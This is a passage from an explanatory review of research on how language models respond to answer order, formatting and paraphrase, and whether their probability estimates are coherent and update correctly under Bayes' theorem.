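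Listing every possible wording of an answer is impractical, so Holtzman and colleagues divide each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt such as "the answer is:". If "U.S. of A." has a probability of 0.01 after the question and 0.0001 after the neutral prompt, the question makes it 100 times as probable. If "Canada" has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.01, the question makes it only 30 times as probable, so the correction ranks "U.S. of A." higher. With the largest GPT-3, the correction raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on common-sense questions and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of science questions. It lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses how a passage continues.

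One experiment tested whether competition between wordings was the cause by reversing the order of questions about cause and effect. "The bar closed because it was 3 AM" became "It was 3 AM so the bar closed", so the model scored the same words, "so the bar closed", after every option. In the original order, GPT-3 gave "it was 3:30AM" a log-probability about 4 lower than "it was 3 AM". In the reversed order, the bar's closing was equally probable after either time. But across the whole test, reversing the order improved uncorrected scores for only four of the eight model sizes, so competition may have had little effect on scores in this test.

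*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition from strings that aren't on the list can't change the chosen option if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If two options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the second would still be behind if it received all of the remaining 0.1. If "Canada" has 0.30 and "U.S. of A." has 0.01, the other strings have 0.69, which is more than the gap of 0.29, so competition could change the choice.

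### Moving the right answer

Most tests now label the options A to D and ask for a letter, which gives each answer a single short name, but models can be biased toward certain letters. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) by moving the right answer to the same position in every question. On the MMLU exam, Llama-30B answered 53.1% of questions correctly with the options in their usual order, 68.2% when the right answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D.

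A model could favor an option because of its letter or its position in the list. Zheng and colleagues measured how often GPT-3.5 found the right answer when it was option A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four percentages. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points with the letters in their usual order and 5.1 with the letters shuffled, so that B could come first, for example. It fell to 1.0 when the researchers removed the letters and had the model write out its choice. GPT-3.5 therefore mainly favored certain letters, although some other models also favored certain positions.

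Zheng and colleagues describe the model's choice as a product:

P(letter) ∝ preference for the letter × belief in the option it labels

Suppose a model's preference is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for D, and its belief is 0.5 in the right option and 0.3 in a wrong one. If the right option is at D and the wrong one at A, the products are 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the model chooses the wrong option. If the two options trade places, the products are 0.20 for the right option and 0.06 for the wrong one, so the model chooses the right option.

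An ideal predictor might also give certain letters a higher probability, because people and machines don't place right answers evenly. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) finds that when language models write quizzes, nearly all of them make D the right answer too rarely. A predictor that recognized such a quiz should give D a lower prior probability. But this doesn't explain the results of Zheng and colleagues well, because models of different sizes from the same family, trained on the same data, had no consistent favorite letter. A preference learned from the frequency of right answers should have been similar in all of them.

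In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for the right answer. None of these models used the long reasoning that some systems produce before answering, but the prompts for two columns asked them to think step by step.

| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
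|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Larger models generally did better, but GPT-5.2 was an exception in Chinese. Its 20.8-point gap between positions is far too large to be due to chance, since each position had 1,425 Chinese questions. Position made almost no difference to DeepSeek models that reasoned at length before answering.

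Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, also found that shuffling the answer options had no meaningful effect on eight reasoning models taking the American law school admission test. The study used three prompts, ranging from the bare question to instructions to act as an expert. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% on 1,037 questions with each prompt. Accuracy this high leaves little room for variation, because a model that gets 1.2% of questions wrong with one prompt and 1.4% with another can change between right and wrong on at most 2.6% of them.

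### Spaces, colons and capital letters

Formatting should matter even less than the order of the options. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents a grammar that generates equivalent layouts for the same prompt. For a layout such as "Passage: … || Answer: …", the grammar can vary the capitalization, the punctuation after each label, the separator between fields and the numbering style, while the wording of the task and the worked examples stay the same.

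One study applied ten random prompt layouts to each of 53 classification tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points across models and numbers of worked examples, and the largest was 76 points, for Llama-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points over a larger set of 320 layouts. No layout was best for every model. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points with one layout, a different layout put the other model ahead by at least 2 points 14% of the time.

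### Typos and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared how several kinds of rewording affect newer models. It altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests in ways meant to preserve the answer, and in a check, 99.8% of the sampled questions kept all the crucial information. For each kind of change, the table shows how many percentage points a model's score fell with the most harmful version, averaged over the six tests.

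| Model | Typos, split words and similar | Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damaged words lowered every model's performance, while paraphrases had little effect on most models. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that its standardized language may have made some questions easier. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's average loss on the worst word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The losses in the table overstate the effect of a typical typo because they come from the worst version in each group.

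Paraphrasing had a larger effect in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026). The average accuracy of six models was 61.5% on the original test questions, 56.4% on paraphrases and 54.5% on versions that referred to things indirectly. On the indirect versions, GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed, but the accuracy of the strongest model, Qwen3-235B, fell by 14.6 points from 83.3%. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested 34 models on paraphrased test questions and reported an average accuracy of 54% on both the first and the last paraphrase of each question.

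If a question's paraphrases are all equally hard but its original wording is easier, models may have seen the original in training. This would explain the drop in performance on the paraphrases, but an ideal predictor that had learned an answer from one wording would use it for any other wording of the same question, just as it would infer "B is A" from "A is B".

### How much comes from the scoring?

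Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format. On a set of school science questions, they first scored Gemma-2 by the probabilities it gave to the listed options. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when they let it write its answers freely and had another model judge whether the meaning was right.

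The first method fails when a model gives the right answer in a form that the score doesn't count, such as "United States" when the list has "U.S. of A." *Look at the Text* (2024) had already compared the written answers of instruction-tuned models with the probabilities of their first tokens, and found the written answers more robust. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored the probabilities of options, so some of their large gaps may have the same cause. But they found even larger gaps when they checked the beginning of the written answer, a strict method that can also miss right answers.

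The argument is convincing for average accuracy, but averages can hide changes on individual questions. A model that gets only the first half of a test right with one wording and only the second half right with another scores 50% both times. Hua and colleagues also had people grade answers to 50 questions from each of six tests. Switching among the 12 templates changed whether the answer was right on 27% of the questions overall and on 48% of a set of graduate-level science questions.

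A judge also doesn't measure probabilities. As in the tests of the reversal curse, the grade can stay the same when the probability changes a lot, while a change from 0.51 to 0.49 can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A better test of consistency would sample many answers to each wording, group them by meaning and compare the frequencies.

Romanou and colleagues divide the variance in correctness into a part that comes from some questions being harder than others and a part that comes from the same question being answered correctly in one version and incorrectly in another. The second part was roughly half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. This share can be large even when rewording affects few questions. If a model always answers 90% of the questions correctly and gets each of the others right in half of the versions, the total variance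 is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and rewording contributes 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, or 53% of it. The researchers also ran each version only once, so some of the changes may come from randomness in the model's output.

### Two authors

Even a perfect predictor of text would respond to wording, because wording is evidence about who is writing. Suppose a collection of text contains questions and answers about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Half come from a medical site, where the answer is "no" 95% of the time, and half from a forum, where it is "no" 50% of the time. The medical site words the question formally in 90% of cases, and the forum in 10%. After a formal question, Bayes' theorem gives

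P(medical site | formal) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

P("no" | formal) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905

After a casual question, the medical site has a probability of only 0.1, and

P("no" | casual) = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.545

A predictor that ignored the wording would answer "no" with probability 0.725 in both cases. Its expected log loss would be about an eighth of a bit higher per question.

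The effect equals the change in the first author's probability times the difference between the authors' answers, here 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36. Wording can matter this much only if it is a strong clue to the author and the authors disagree. An extra space after a colon is a weak clue to anything, so it should barely change an ideal predictor's probabilities.

Language models seem to make inferences about authors. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) tested Alpaca, an early chat model, on questions that often attract false answers. Before Alpaca began to answer, they could predict from its internal activations, better than chance, whether the answer would be true. Fine-tuning it on true answers to some of the questions raised its share of true answers to unrelated questions from 32% to 58%, as judged by people. The training answers contained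 no facts relevant to the test questions, so the researchers suggest that the model learned to write like a truthful kind of author.

Similarly, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that OpenAI's Codex wrote buggier code after a prompt with subtle bugs, even when told to write correct code. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains that buggy code tends to precede more buggy code in the training data, and notes that the gap between prompts with and without bugs grew with model size. The preference for certain option positions, however, mostly shrank in larger models. This difference would be expected if larger models predict text better, since inferring a careless programmer from bugs improves prediction, whereas an arbitrary preference for a letter doesn't.

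### When wording is evidence about the facts

The knuckle example is about what people write, and the wording there gives no evidence about arthritis itself, so a chatbot asked for the truth should give both users the same answer. But wording can also be evidence about the facts. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) give the example of a measuring cup filled to the middle. People are more likely to call it "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" has some evidence that it was full before. Similarly, a doctor who says that 85% of patients survive a treatment, rather than that 15% die, may be hinting that it works better than the usual treatment.

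Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two descriptions information equivalent when a listener can draw no inference relevant to the choice from the speaker's decision to use one instead of the other. Descriptions can be logically equivalent without meeting this condition. The ideal response to a change in wording then depends on what the change reveals and on the predictor's task:

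| Change in wording | Ideal predictor of text | Ideal forecaster of facts |
|---|---|---|
| "Half empty" for "half full", asked about the cup's past | Changes its probabilities | Changes its probabilities |
| Casual for formal, asked about arthritis | Changes its probabilities | Doesn't change them |
| New order of options, known to be random | Doesn't change them | Doesn't change them |

To find out which case applies, researchers could first collect text in which people chose each wording themselves, then compare the answers that follow each wording, as well as the true answers. In the knuckle example, this would show a gap of 0.36 between the wordings in what people write and no gap in the facts. A pure text predictor should reproduce the 0.36 gap, and it would also be failing if it showed none. A model that is supposed to report facts should show no gap.

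The prompt could make the wording irrelevant to both tasks by stating who will answer and that a coin toss chose the wording. An ideal predictor's gap between the wordings would then disappear. If a model's gap remains over many questions, it is a fault, whatever the training text was like. The prompt has to mention the coin toss, because otherwise a model can reasonably treat the wording as a clue.

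Zheng and colleagues ran a close version of this test on the order of options. They told GPT-3.5 that the options had been randomly shuffled and to consider them without bias. The standard deviation across letters rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 points, when it should have fallen toward zero.

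## Do the probabilities of related claims add up?

A forecaster should give the same answer to two wordings of one question. The rules of probability also limit which combinations of answers to related questions can be correct. For example, the chances that a new shop will survive the year and that it will close must add up to 100%. If a chatbot gives 70% and 40%, we can tell that at least one number is wrong before the year is over.

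### Four tests

Let A be the claim that it will snow on Friday, and B the claim that it will be windy. A coherent forecaster's probabilities satisfy these rules:

- P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Breaking this rule is the conjunction fallacy.
- P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).
- P(A) = P(B) P(A | B) + P(not B) P(A | not B), the law of total probability.

Suppose the probability of snow is 0.3, of wind 0.5, and of both 0.2. By the third rule, the probability of at least one of them must be 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6. The probability of snow is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 if it is windy and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if it isn't. The last rule holds because 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, the overall probability of snow.

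Researchers take a model's estimates either from the numbers it writes or from the probabilities it assigns to answer words. They usually ask each question in a separate conversation so that the model can't adjust its answers to match. This also resembles ordinary use, where different people ask related questions. Most prompts tell the model to estimate probabilities or act as a forecaster, which weakens the defense that its answers are inconsistent only because it is imitating writers who disagree.

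### Human-like errors

In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed using consistency checks to evaluate models with more knowledge than their examiners. Paleka and other colleagues later tested forecasts related by negation, conjunction or conditional probability. As Andrews explains, they measured a violation by how much an adversary could improve the forecasts regardless of the outcome. They found substantial violations even in models that reasoned at length, and more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

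In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) made an early systematic comparison of language models' errors with human errors. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as whether a random day in England in 2025 would be rainy and whether it would be cold. For each pair, the models estimated the probability of each event, of both events, of at least one, and of each without the other.

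The researchers then combined the answers in ways that should give zero, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). When people take this test, the result is close to zero on average if the expression adds as many probabilities as it subtracts. It is positive if the expression adds one more than it subtracts, and about twice as large if it adds two more. All four models showed the same pattern. Deviations were smaller in the larger models, but none was fully coherent.

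Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment from 2020. According to this theory, a person who wants to judge the chance of snow imagines N days and counts the x days on which it snows. The person then adds β imaginary days with snow and β without:

answer = (x + β) / (N + 2β)

The added days act as a prior, which keeps a small sample from leading to an answer of 0 or 1. If θ is the person's underlying probability, the average answer is

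θ × N/(N + 2β) + β/(N + 2β)

With eight imagined days and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. The person's 0.3 for snow becomes 0.34, and the 0.6 for snow or wind becomes 0.58. The table applies the formula to three expressions that should equal zero.

| Expression | Underlying probabilities | Average answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.6 | 0.34 + 0.50 − 0.26 − 0.58 | 0 |
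| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 | 0.34 + 0.34 − 0.58 | 0.10 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.6 | 0.26 + 0.18 + 0.34 − 0.58 | 0.20 |

Each answer is a reasonable Bayesian estimate by itself, but they conflict because the theory uses a prior centered on 0.5 for every question. A coherent forecaster cannot initially assign 0.5 to "snow or wind" and also assign 0.5 to each of the three ways it can happen.

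The theory also predicts how much the answers to a repeated question vary. With the same numbers, their standard deviation is 0.14 for an event with an underlying probability of 0.5 and 0.08 for one with an underlying probability of 0.1. A graph of the variance against the average answer therefore looks like an upside-down U, both for people and for the four models.

This evidence doesn't uniquely support the Bayesian Sampler. Someone who answered 0.5 to every question would get results of 0, 0.5 and 1 for the three expressions, so the pattern mainly shows that something pulls the answers toward 0.5. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory, in which people make random mistakes when reading their imagined samples, fits the models equally well. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because next-token prediction can be a form of Bayesian averaging. But their argument assumes that the words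 of a prompt are exchangeable, which they admit is not strictly true. The models may instead have learned the human pattern from human text.

### Negation and three-way choices

The Bayesian Sampler predicts that the probabilities of a claim and its negation will add up to 1 on average, since (0.8θ + 0.1) + (0.8(1 − θ) + 0.1) = 1. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested this rule on Jev, a system from the company TypeSafe that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, and compared it with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, on 160 items. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, a statement could follow from a passage, contradict it or do neither.

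The researchers asked separately whether each label applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two did. They took Qwen's probabilities both from the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its first word and from numbers it wrote. They didn't collect written numbers for the questions about the other two labels.

| | Coherent value | Jev | Qwen, first word | Qwen, written number |
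|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of P(X) + P(not X) from 1 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| "Yes" to both X and not X, out of 480 pairs | 0 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both X and not X, out of 480 pairs | 0 | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Average P(X) | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Average P(not X) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Average P(one of the other two) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.43 | not tested |

By design, exactly one of the three labels applies, so a coherent forecaster's probabilities for them add up to 1 and average 1/3.

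Qwen's errors depended heavily on how the researchers measured its probabilities. Its first words tended toward "no", while its written numbers tended toward "yes". On whether a statement followed from the passage, the first-word method gave an average probability of 0.11 for "it does" and 0.42 for "it does not". These averages sum to 0.53 instead of 1, so they are hard to interpret as a belief about the passage.

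A confident system tends to break the negation rule by less, since a pair such as 0.99 and 0.02 adds up to nearly 1. Li and colleagues therefore also compared only the pairs where Jev and Qwen's first word gave X similar probabilities. Jev's average error fell to 0.028, while Qwen's was still 0.257.

Jev also broke the rules, by about five times as much as random variation between repeated requests could explain. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. The Bayesian Sampler would produce this total if its average answer were 0.72θ + 0.14. The same formula predicts an average of 0.62 for "one of the other two", which matches Jev's average. But it also predicts 0.62 for "not X", where Jev averaged 0.67. A pull toward the middle therefore explains some of Jev's errors but not how it handles the word "not". It also doesn't explain Qwen's first-word answers, which were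 too low for every kind of question.

Qwen ran without step-by-step reasoning, so these results may not apply to stronger models. Li and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly.

### Success, failure and conjunctions

In everyday situations without numbers, many recent models break the negation rule. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam. In separate prompts, the models estimated the probability that the student would pass and the probability that the student would not.

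For 14 of the 16 models, the two numbers added up to between 104% and 117% on average. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they averaged 95% and 92%. When a scenario stated the success rate, every model repeated it and the totals were correct, so the errors arose when a model had to form its own estimate.

Cho and Koshiyama call totals above 100% optimistic and totals below 100% pessimistic, but this interpretation is doubtful. Their score is

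score = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

so exaggerating the chance of failure raises it just as much as exaggerating the chance of success. Claude Haiku 4.5 counts as optimistic with a score of about 6, yet in a breakdown of its answers, its average was 49.8% for success and 56.4% for failure. The score is good evidence of incoherence but weak evidence of optimism.

Conjunction errors were rare in English. Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 made none, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made them in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. The test used only ten sets of claims per language, so these percentages are rough. The same five models did much worse when the evidence for a claim got stronger in steps, moving their probabilities in the wrong direction 28% to 33% of the time.

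The conjunction rule is easier to satisfy than the negation rule. If a model gives A a probability of 0.6, any probability from 0 to 0.6 for "A and B" satisfies the conjunction rule, whereas the negation rule allows only 0.4 for "not A". A model can therefore greatly overestimate a conjunction without breaking the rule.

### Hidden causes

The law of total probability is a more demanding test because it requires several estimates to be consistent with each other. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) applied it to seven recent models in cases where they had to infer a hidden fact from records.

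In one example, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and the prompt gives the past record of each. One of the three is a newspaper called the *Gazette*. A model has to estimate the chance of closure directly, the chance that the *Gazette* is careful, and the chance of closure in each case. The correct values satisfy

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

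where 0.258 is the probability that the *Gazette* is careful, 0.114 and 0.374 are the probabilities of closure if it is careful and if it is careless, and 0.307 is the overall probability of closure.

Potash compares a model's direct answer with the answer implied by its other estimates and measures the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. If a model answers 0.35 directly but its other estimates imply 0.307, the gap is −0.62 − (−0.81) ≈ 0.20. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

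A gap can arise because a model's answers vary with the wording, or because its estimates really conflict. To separate these causes, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". The variance of the gap across wordings measures rewording noise. The persistent gap is what remains after a correction for this noise:

persistent gap² = average of (mean gap over three wordings)² − noise variance / 3

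If a question has gaps of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, its mean gap is 0.3 and its noise variance is 0.01. It contributes 0.3² − 0.01/3 ≈ 0.087, which corresponds to a persistent gap of √0.087 ≈ 0.29. Gaps of −0.3, 0 and 0.3 have a mean of zero, so they add nothing to the persistent gap.

| Model | Average size of gap | Rewording noise | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
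| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

For the two most coherent models, the direct answer differed from the implied one by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, while Gemini's tended to remain. Averaging GLM's answers over several wordings would therefore remove much of its inconsistency. The estimates of the persistent gaps are uncertain because they come from only 83 cases, and only those for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku are significantly above zero statistically. DeepSeek's persistent gap is larger than its average gap because the persistent measure gives extra weight to a few large errors.

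Models did well on plain calculations with all the numbers given, and at making the probabilities of the possible hidden causes add up to 1. The gaps were largest when a claim had several parts and the prompt described the sources' reliability only in words such as "usually". In these cases, the gaps averaged 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

No single bias explains the gaps. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its other estimates implied, while Gemini's tended to be lower. The size and direction of the gap varied from question to question, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't help. Longer reasoning didn't help either. GPT and Opus used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, and DeepSeek used 16,900. When one model answered several wordings of the same question, its gap was no smaller for the wording that led to more reasoning.

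Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer was 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth, in log-odds, as when the gap was at most 0.1. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, because

gap ≤ error of the direct answer + error of the implied answer

A large gap therefore means that at least one of the two answers is far from the truth, but it doesn't show which. When the gap was above 0.5, the implied answer was the better one in 64% of Gemini's cases and 28% of Haiku's. A small gap doesn't mean that either answer is accurate, because both can be wrong by the same amount.

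### Guaranteed losses

Each of these tests checks only one rule, but a Dutch book can exploit a violation of any of them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models to forecast a stock's next daily return from its last 60. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form, such as "not in the lowest range". They then computed the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of total stake.

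In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a moderate loss, 0.3833 to a moderate gain and 0.8167 to either. The first two add up to only 0.7833, so a bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each of them and sell a third of a ticket on the combined event. The guaranteed profit is

(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 ≈ 0.011

This is also the smallest change that can repair the forecasts. Raising 0.4000 and 0.3833 by 0.011 and lowering 0.8167 by 0.011 makes them add up. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the largest guaranteed profit always equals the smallest amount by which the probabilities must be allowed to move to become coherent.

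The average profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 0.199 means at least one forecast would have to move by about 20 percentage points to make the forecasts coherent. Accuracy varied far less between models, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models were usually more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so random variation explains little of its incoherence. The guaranteed profit rose when the researchers added questions about two stocks together or about several days. It fell almost to zero when the model answered all 14 questions in one prompt.

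Irrelevant notes in the prompt could increase the profit about tenfold. The researchers tested GPT-OSS-120B with seven notes from the person asking for the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and most had a statistically significant effect. Naming the company and adding a news headline also made the forecasts less coherent, although both might help a forecaster.

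One of the two most harmful notes said that the writer's gut feeling was a probability of "around 70%". This failure is less convincing than it seems because the same note accompanied every question. It therefore supported a 70% chance that the return would fall in a range when the question asked about that, and a 70% chance that it would not when the question asked the opposite. These are different pieces of evidence, so even an ideal forecaster who gave the writer's opinion some weight could give probabilities that add up to more than 1. This explanation does not apply to the notes about the coffee and the phone battery.

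The researchers also asked about returns two, five and ten years ahead and found average profits of 0.007 to 0.008. But they studied only stock returns and tested the notes on only one model.

### Training for coherence

Ordinary chat training affects coherence, but the direction varies between models. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven models before and after it. The combined probability of success and failure fell in all five Qwen models and rose in all four Llama models. It went from 116% to almost exactly 100% for Qwen3-14B and from 94% to 119% for Llama-3.2-3B.

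Andrews proposes training a model directly for coherence, by penalizing it in proportion to the largest profit that someone betting against it could guarantee. A second model could search for questions that expose contradictions. Andrews did not train a model this way.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tried a similar method on small models. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, which learned true and false statements while paying a penalty for two kinds of contradiction:

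penalty for negation = |P(A) + P(not A) − 1| / 2

penalty for format = |P(A) in one format − P(A) in another| / 2

One format was a yes-or-no question in Russian, and the other was a true-or-false question in English.

In the first experiment, the negation penalty on new statements fell to almost zero, but in two of the four runs the models' probabilities became coherent without tracking which statements were true. In one form of this failure, every probability was close to 0.5. In another, the answers were extreme and consistent but wrong.

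Dragonevskiy then added to the training objective a third term that penalized the squared error of the model's probabilities on statements known to be true or false. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| | Before training | Trained on facts only | Trained on facts, with both kinds of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation penalty | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Format penalty | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
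| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

A penalty of 0.282 means that the sum of the probabilities of a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.56. Training on facts alone greatly improved accuracy but did not fix this inconsistency. The full method removed nearly all of it with no loss of accuracy.

The penalty for contradictions accounts for only part of the improvement. Adding only the squared-error term also lowered the negation penalty, to 0.118, because a model that learns to call a statement true and its negation false will also tend to be coherent. But this term didn't improve agreement between formats, so the improvement there came from penalizing contradictions.

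The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model, and with a phrase for negation that had not appeared in training. It was less reliable on a model with 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs got only 51% of the facts right. All the tests used statements built from templates, so they don't show whether the gains extend to ordinary questions.

Another approach takes less compute. It moves the model's answers to the nearest coherent set without changing the model. On the untrained model, this raised accuracy from 53% to 61% for statements paired with their negations, but lowered it from 50% to 47% for pairs of paraphrases. Making two answers agree helps only if the compromise is closer to the truth, and adjusting a good answer to fit a bad one can make it worse.

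### Coherent answers can all be wrong

A model trained for coherence can still be uninformative, or as wrong as the forecaster in the Sahara. Li and colleagues point out that a model could pass all their tests by answering 1/3 to every question about a single label and 2/3 to every question about its negation, though these answers would convey nothing about any item.

Large models can also look coherent just because they are overconfident. Dragonevskiy found that Qwen2.5-7B had almost no contradictions between related statements within one format, even before the training experiments. But it gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere, including for invented facts it could not have known. Probabilities of 1 for a statement and 0 for its negation add up to 1, as they should, even if the statement is false.

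Paleka and colleagues found that more coherent models were usually more accurate, as did Andrews and Sarkar, which supports the use of coherence tests. But none of those models had trained on the tests. When training rewards coherence itself, a model can earn the reward without becoming more accurate, as happened in the collapsed runs. A low rate of contradictions is then much weaker evidence that the model's forecasts are accurate, so researchers have to test it on questions with known answers.

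## Do models revise their probabilities as Bayes' theorem requires?

A forecaster's probabilities can add up correctly and still change in the wrong way when new evidence arrives. Suppose someone has been sneezing for a week, and the cause is either a cold or an allergy. A model gives the cold a probability of 0.2 and is then told that the person has a fever. How much the 0.2 should change depends on the probabilities the model gives to a fever with a cold and to a fever with an allergy.

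### Measuring an update

In log-odds form, Bayes' theorem says that the change in belief equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

log [P(cold | fever) / P(allergy | fever)] − log [P(cold) / P(allergy)] = log [P(fever | cold) / P(fever | allergy)]

The left side is the observed update and the right side is the expected one. To run the test, a researcher gets the prior, the two likelihoods and the posterior from the same model, each in a separate conversation. The table shows two imaginary models that differ only in their last answer.

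| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a cold | 0.20 (−2 bits) | 0.20 (−2 bits) |
| Probability of a fever with a cold | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Probability of a fever with an allergy | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Expected update | log₂ 8 = 3 bits | log₂ 8 = 3 bits |
| Probability of a cold, given the fever | 0.67 (1 bit) | 0.50 (0 bits) |
| Observed update | 3 bits | 2 bits |

Model 1 passes. Model 2 fails because it moves by 2 bits when its own numbers for the fever imply a move of 3. The result doesn't depend on whether a doctor would agree with the numbers in the table. A bad prior can't cause a failure either, although Gupta and colleagues attributed most of the errors on coin flips to bad priors. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring how far models defer to their users' opinions, makes a similar comparison and takes no position on whether the numbers reflect anything inside the model.

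Separate conversations matter here for the same reason as in the tests of related claims. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) instead asked all their questions in one conversation. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor before and after learning that one of the two people had recently performed surgery. They also estimated the percentages of doctors and nurses who perform surgery.

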